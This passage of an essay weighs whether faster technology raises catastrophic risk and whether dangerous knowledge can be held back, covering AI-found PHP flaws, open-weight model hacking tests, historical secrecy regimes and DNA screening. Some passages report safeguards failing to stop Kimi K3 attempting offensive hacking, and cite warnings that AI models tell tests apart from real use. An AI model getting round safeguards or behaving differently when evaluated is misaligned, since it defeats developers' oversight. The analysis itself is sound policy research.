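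Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the risk to fall eventually. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to pay more for safety. The yearly risk first rises and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one of their numerical examples, skipping ten years of the dangerous period raises the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

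This result needs everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed calendar. In simplified form, with a scale added to make the numbers easier to read,

risk in year t = 0.01 × (1 + t)^k ÷ (1 + t)²

The top of the fraction is the danger from technology, which grows faster when k is larger. The bottom is safety, which improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. If k is 0.5, the yearly risks never add up to more than 0.02, so the chance of surviving for ever is 98%. If k is 1.5, the chance of surviving the first century is 83%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 14%, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

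The weapons example lies between these cases because research on the protection speeds up but roll-out does not. Faster research can cut the exposure to each weapon from 5 years to no less than 3, while the number of weapons still without protection keeps rising. Further increases in speed therefore reduce total risk by less and less, and overload the people who have to respond.

The effect of speed is also less certain if the danger comes from making discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with them. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. Going faster increases the total if two experiments at once are more than twice as dangerous as one. It can reduce the total if shared precautions cover both, as testing a city's sewage for germs might.

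In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more carefully that some rate of technological growth minimises risk, and that this rate is usually above zero and possibly high. This is a good argument against stagnation, but it is weaker support for a tenfold acceleration, which could exceed the safest rate.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly about government. Their more optimistic results assume that policy responds to danger as well as it can, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse those results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) mentions that people might fail to coordinate, or that AI systems with fixed values might take charge before anyone had recognised the risk. If laws take years to pass while technology changes in months, safety policy starts to resemble the fixed-calendar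 case.

### The returns to faster science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) tries to quantify how pausing science for a year would compare with carrying on as usual. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward what he calls the "time of perils", when many more people can engineer dangerous viruses. A pause would delay both the benefits and the danger.

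He takes his estimates of the danger from a tournament in which 170 people forecast catastrophes and debated their answers. Half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and half were experts on the risks. He derives death rates from these estimates, which the table shows as yearly deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people.

| | Extra deaths per year, share of population | Number of people |
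|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 170,000 |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 3.2 million |
| Level at which faster science stops being worthwhile | About 0.15% | 12 million |

Faster science is clearly better than a pause if only deaths are counted. The answer is much less clear when Clancy includes the risk that civilisation ends. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly chance of about 0.02% that this happens. At that level, a pause is better for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. The threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years if the superforecasters' much lower figure is used instead.

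Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. He estimates about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, but notes that even a small chance of an enormous loss could outweigh the benefits.

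These forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how much AI has changed the risk since. Clancy also studies a change of about one year in the progress of ordinary science, which is much smaller than a century of progress in a decade.

His report includes an argument that speed favours defenders. Large organisations get new technology first because they can afford it, and small groups get it some years later. Most people do not want to commit mass murder, so the groups that do tend to be small. If the number of technologies grows by a share g each year and small groups wait T years,

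technologies open to large organisations ÷ technologies open to small groups = (1 + g)^T

With growth of 4% a year and a wait of 20 years, large organisations have 2.2 times as many technologies to draw on. If growth doubles to 8%, they have 4.7 times as many.

But the wait might shrink too. If discovery and copying both become ten times faster, growth is about 48% a year, the wait is 2 years, and the ratio is 2.2 again. Clancy considers whether AI might give small groups some of the newest technologies immediately. If it gives them half, doubling growth from 4% to 8% raises the ratio only from about 1.4 to 1.6. Protecting people with a technology also requires someone to deliver it.

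### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Software is the best early test, because AI has already made it much quicker to find flaws and the dates are public. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers noticed several PHP bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. An attacker could use the two critical bugs to run programs on someone else's server without a password.

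The fixes came out on 21 October. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Attackers were only slightly behind, with the first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity soon after the fixes appeared, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites.

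By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass break-ins. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. We cannot tell from the lack of damage, because many operators installed the fix or restricted their sites in time. The servers that nobody updated are better evidence, and Arghire notes that many run outdated versions of PHP. If most of those servers stay unharmed over the next year, the danger was probably smaller than people feared.

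This was a success for defenders, who used AI to find the flaws and fixed them before they caused much harm. It also shows that a decision not to fix a bug can become outdated. The 2024 bugs became dangerous because people got better at attacking, and old lists of bugs judged harmless may contain many more like them.

### Proofs and broken keys

A better remedy is to prove that a program cannot have a given kind of flaw. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

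In the example of a program with 100 flaws, attackers lost their advantage once defenders had found nearly all of them. For one type of flaw, a proof can get defenders to that point directly. In 2001 Anderson thought that completely checking a system's critical parts was a distant prospect, but it now looks much closer. The proofs are narrow, however. Some show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, but only for programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of chips and with inputs up to a set size. Programmers also use far more than 123 libraries, and a proof protects only people who install the version it covers.

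Encryption is an example of protection that arrived before the attack. The RSA system depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how that record was broken twice in September. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's AI agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. Weis said many organisations with large data centres could now break 1,024-bit keys.

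Most people were already safe from this. American standards had ruled out 1,024-bit keys for government use after 2013, and by the usual estimate a 2,048-bit key takes about four billion times as much work to break. Anyone who switched then was protected more than a decade early. Old devices that still use short keys are exposed, and switching to longer keys cannot protect messages that were encrypted with short ones and that someone intercepted and stored years ago.

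### Organisations that update slowly

The same security fix can protect one company within hours and another only after months. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call the slow ones "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

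The American credit agency Equifax shows how this happens. In March 2017 the makers of a program it used announced a serious flaw in the software. Equifax told its staff and fixed most of its systems within days, but missed an application on an old part of its network. Chinese government hackers got in on 13 May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and a complete list of the company's equipment, but the company had not acted on this advice.

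Murphy and Stone argue that most slow organisations have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If breaking into a company would earn a criminal $5,000 but takes $10,000 worth of skilled work, it isn't worth doing. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the company becomes worth attacking even though its defences have not changed.

AI also leaves defenders less time to fix flaws. Murphy and Stone cite research that found skilled people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. If AI cuts that to one day, a company that takes two weeks to update would be exposed for 13 days.

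Defenders can use AI to find forgotten servers and install fixes, but Lohn lists the need for reliability and bureaucracy among their disadvantages. Several people may have to approve an update, whereas an attacker whose program fails can usually try again.

This seems a more serious problem than any shortage of good fixes. Murphy and Stone predicted a dramatic rise in attacks. The PHP episode did less damage than their prediction would suggest, though it was only one case. They also note that companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack. The worst period might therefore be fairly short, but many people could lose money or medical care before it ended.

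### How long defenders have

Defenders can act before a new AI ability becomes widespread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better chips and methods make training cheaper, so more people can afford a model of a given standard. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest developers build stronger models for the same money, so those developers usually reach a dangerous ability first. Pilz and colleagues call the time before malicious users get it the "critical period", when defenders can use the leading models to find flaws that weaker ones would miss.

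Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models soon catch up with the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

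These are averages over many tests, so a particular dangerous ability could spread earlier or later than average. Defenders get more time if a developer lets them use a model before its release. They get less if criminals find a way round a closed model's safeguards or steal the model, and none if the developer publishes the trained parameters immediately.

Six months is long enough to fix a flaw like those in PHP and for a well-run company to install the update. But Equifax left its application unrepaired for almost as long, nearly five months. Six months is far too short to produce vaccines or protective equipment. Even the Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months, and good gas masks took about 21 months in the First World War.

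If progress speeds up, a model three months ahead of its rivals may be much better than they are. That would help defenders design a vaccine or find a bug, but it would not give factories more time to produce the vaccine. Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, possibly including biotechnology, even a much better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one.

Working on protections first, as Bostrom proposed, would help more. In the weapons example with research ten times faster, the lag disappears if work on the protection begins 3.2 years before work on the weapon. Starting early is hard for a vaccine, because nobody knows which germ to prepare for, but easier for protections that work against many threats, such as air filters, stocks of good masks and longer encryption keys.

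## Whether dangerous knowledge can be held back at its source

A control can be worth having even if it eventually fails, because slowing attackers down gives defenders more time, just as an early start does. In the example with research ten times faster, people were exposed to each new weapon for 3.2 years. If a control kept every weapon's design from attackers for one extra year, the exposure would fall to 2.2 years.

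### Licensed presses and banned books

A censor can read a book before it goes to press or ban it afterwards. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* explains that the Latin word *censura* covered both. Some rulers also controlled the presses. From 1586 the English government banned presses outside London, except for one each in Oxford and Cambridge. Two years later a group of Puritans began printing attacks on the bishops with a press they moved from house to house. Officials took about ten months to catch the printers.

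The papacy issued its first general index of banned books in 1559. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert found in *Freedom of the Press?* that such bans reduced the printing of forbidden authors but also slowed the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. In a summary of the work, Becker and colleagues conclude that censorship can help quell dissent but also lead to the loss of creative minds.

Some of that loss came from books that scholars never wrote because censorship discouraged work on forbidden ideas. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, estimate that censorship cut their measure of publications per Italian scholar by about a third, and that about half of the fall came from scholars choosing safer subjects.

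The bans were weakest at borders. Comino, Galasso and Graziano report in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* that Venice had hardly any censorship until 1547, when a change in the European balance of power altered its relations with the pope. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, he had his last great book printed in Protestant Leiden.

The censors were also trying to stop heresy, which is not the same as preventing harm. They banned Johann Weyer's attack on the witch trials, while printers in Catholic Venice and Lyon published new editions of the *Malleus*.

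### The fission secret

The physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission secret in 1939 had a much better idea of the danger. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews. A chain reaction is possible only if a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others. In February Leo Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot to suggest that nobody should publish the finding if uranium turned out to do this. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the subject privately.

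Joliot's team did not reply, and published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's group kept trying, and by early April leading British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal had agreed to cooperate. Enrico Fermi, who had first answered Szilard with "Nuts!", had reluctantly agreed to delay his own paper.

Joliot still refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as he knew, two refugees were promoting. He also needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. A press report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced his result, so there seemed little left to hide. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, and both countries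 began official research.

A second attempt, in 1940, worked. France was collapsing, and physicists who had opposed secrecy changed their minds. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send him sensitive papers before publication. His committee circulated the dangerous ones privately and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement "very successful" and stresses that it was voluntary.

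One of the withheld results was Fermi's measurement showing that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. German scientists made their own measurement, concluded that carbon would not work and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That may overstate its importance, because another German physicist realised that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but the army judged heavy water cheaper than very pure carbon and never gave the project anything like the Manhattan Project's budget.

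Withholding papers also drew attention to the research. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and in 1942 he urged Stalin to start work on a bomb. Spies then gave the Soviet Union much of the unpublished research, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

After the war, outsiders could work out a good deal about the bomb for themselves. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how nine University of Pennsylvania scientists who had worked on radar during the war set out in autumn 1945 to deduce the bomb's technical details. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years. But they had no plutonium, and a shortage of bomb material has done far more than secrecy to keep the number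 of nuclear states at nine.

### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, restricts weapons and chemicals without trying to hide how to make poison gas. Its 193 member states have agreed not to make or keep chemical weapons. They declare any stocks they have, along with factories that handle certain chemicals, and international inspectors check both. Companies can still use many of these chemicals for peaceful purposes.

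No agreement to restrict a text has achieved anything comparable to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than half the weight of all the gas armies used in the First World War. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

Some governments have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors can count declared weapons much more easily than they can find hidden ones. Syria joined in 2013, but its air force killed about 90 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. It also dropped chlorine, which inspectors cannot track closely because so many waterworks and factories need it. In 2018, according to the British authorities, Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent, and a woman who later came across the poison died.

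Gas was also easier to ban than explosives would have been. Good masks had made it less useful against well-equipped armies, so most governments gave up little by joining the treaty.

### Encryption as a munition

In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and criminals by classifying it legally as a weapon. Companies could generally export only software with keys of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1997 a student at Berkeley used a network of ordinary computers to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

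In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program for strong encryption called Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon appeared abroad despite United States export rules. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of it back into a computer. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, years after strong encryption had left the country.

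The rules were meant to help American spies, but they mainly affected ordinary foreign customers, who used whatever encryption came with their browser. Anyone determined to hide messages could get strong software. The rules were also still making the public less safe fifteen years after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick about a third of secure websites into using the old export-grade keys, because nobody had removed them.

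### How many people have to comply?

| Case | What people tried to control | Who had to cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic book bans | Texts | Printers across Europe | Less printing in Catholic cities, but books came out elsewhere |
| Fission, 1939 | Research papers | Laboratories in at least four countries | Failed within about two months |
| Fission, 1940 | Research papers | American scientists and journal editors | Kept key results from Germany |
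| Chemical weapons | Stocks, chemicals and factories | 193 governments | Declared stocks destroyed, some violations |
| Encryption | Software | Anyone with a copy | Strong programs spread abroad anyway |

Materials and equipment were generally easier to control than text. A tonne of nerve agent takes up space, needs a factory and is gone once destroyed, whereas people can make new copies of a text as long as one survives. The English press rules are a partial exception, since a press was small enough to hide in a house.

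The success of 1940 shows that people can hold back text when very few of them have it and they share a strong reason to keep quiet. Suppose each laboratory has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 77% for five laboratories and 8% for fifty. If war raised each laboratory's chance to 99%, the figure for fifty would be 61%. An accelerant makes secrecy harder because it increases the number of people who can discover or copy the same thing.

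### Closed and open-weight models

A closed AI model runs only on computers that its developer controls or rents. The developer can record what people ask, close a customer's account, make the model refuse dangerous requests, or withdraw it altogether. No printer had these powers over a book, and they make a closed model easier to control than any earlier means of spreading instructions, as long as the safeguards work. The safeguards have often been weak, as most of the novices in the computer-based biology trial found.

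Developers have also begun to limit who can use their strongest models. Anthropic does this with Mythos, and in February 2026 OpenAI began giving security professionals fuller help with hacking tasks if they prove their identity. Both resemble Breit's committee in giving sensitive material to people with a reason to have it. But Breit had a national monopoly over the journals, whereas an AI developer controls only its own models.

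An open-weight model is much more like a book. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Users can also retrain their own copies. The American standards institute NIST reports that in British and American government tests, safeguards did not stop Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, from attempting offensive hacking.

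However, Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while they completed 28.5. In another test, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it failed to take full control in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards. These stay on for the public, so the stronger models might refuse a criminal's request that Kimi K3 would attempt.

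The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for the gap. An American official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training material would have contained few answers to them. If this is right, a closed model's refusals can also limit what models trained on its answers learn. But Moonshot may have put less work into K3's hacking ability, and its next model was much better at hacking.

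### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Before releasing the weights, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks it used to improve the model. The company said it wanted to avoid advancing the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws.

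| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding ability, and much of hacking is ordinary coding, so a much larger cut would probably have weakened that ability.

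Anyone who wanted the skill that Moonshot removed from Kimi could use DeepSeek's model instead, or try to train the skill back into Kimi. Even so, Moonshot did not release the strongest version it could have made, and a rule that every developer followed would achieve more than one company's restraint. Without such a rule, restrictions on closed models delay attackers only until an open model catches up, which currently takes about six or seven months for hacking.

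China is also considering legal limits. According to AsiaOne, draft rules published in October would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. Like the American encryption rules, they would apply to software that is easy to copy.

### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, access to physical materials can still be controlled. Scientists who want a particular DNA sequence usually order it from a company, and many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening can keep the materials from someone who already has instructions, whether those came from a book, a closed AI model or an open one.

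AI can weaken this control too. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available software to design altered versions of dangerous proteins. Screening programs could not reliably detect the DNA that encodes them. The team and the screening companies then improved the programs, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the missed ones would have worked.

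The researchers handled the discovery much as Breit's committee had handled fission. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked in confidence with the companies for ten months and delayed publication until the repairs were in wide use. The paper then appeared in *Science*, but anyone who wants the sensitive data has to apply to a non-profit organisation, identify themselves and explain what they need it for. The rules also allow the data to be released if the danger passes.

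Screening DNA orders works only where companies do it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening went from a voluntary practice to government policy in the United States, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. A new American policy of 5 November 2026 carries penalties, including loss of funding, and covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy applies only to people who receive federal research money. Private buyers can still use suppliers that do not screen, which have lower costs than those that do. Congress is considering bills to cover the whole market.

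### Who decides, and at what cost

Any of these controls gives somebody the power to decide what others may know. A company that keeps its best hacking model for approved customers chooses which hospitals and governments get it, and it can use the model itself. A government that approves the customers could favour its allies or its own spies. The National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret so that it could use it for spying, which delayed Microsoft's fix. Open-weight models spread that power more widely, which is a good reason not to ban them just because some users are criminals.

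Defenders also lose tools. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small charity may not qualify for a restricted model, and some organisations cannot send confidential code to another company. Attackers and owners use the same skill to find flaws, so removing it from a model also hurts owners, especially those with few alternatives.

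Experts also misjudge what is dangerous. In 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper that pointed to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb, without realising what he had described, and Szilard persuaded him to withhold it. Two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process that June because they saw no connection with fission. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may not notice dangerous abilities before release. A developer who finds such an ability after release can correct a closed model but not the copies of an open one.

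Some controls burden honest users much more than others. DNA screening inconveniences few honest customers if it is quick and cheap, while restrictions on coding models affect millions of programmers. The case for control is therefore much stronger for a few biological materials than for general knowledge of software.

### A record that would show whether controls work

Controls on DNA sales can be judged against fairly clear targets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want genetic material to stay cheap and easy for honest customers to buy.

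Even those targets would let some dangerous orders through. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting it, and one who knows which suppliers do not screen has a much better chance. Monrad and colleagues therefore want the public information to leave would-be attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. Governments could publish overall results from undercover orders without naming the companies. If detection stayed above 90% across the whole market for several years, that would be good evidence that screening was working. Screening would be failing if a tenth of suppliers still filled such orders after it became law.

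An outside laboratory could measure how much it costs to restore the skill that the developer removed from a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a few thousand dollars were enough, the removal would delay only careless attackers. If it took millions, the removal would be an obstacle for small groups but not for governments.

Evidence on whether closed models' restrictions work would have to come from actual crimes. Police and security companies could record which models attackers used and when. If attackers regularly began using a new skill only after it appeared in an open model, the restrictions would have given defenders the time between its appearance in closed models and in open ones. If attackers were already getting the skill from closed models, the restrictions would have failed. A few years without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence, because very few people try to cause one.
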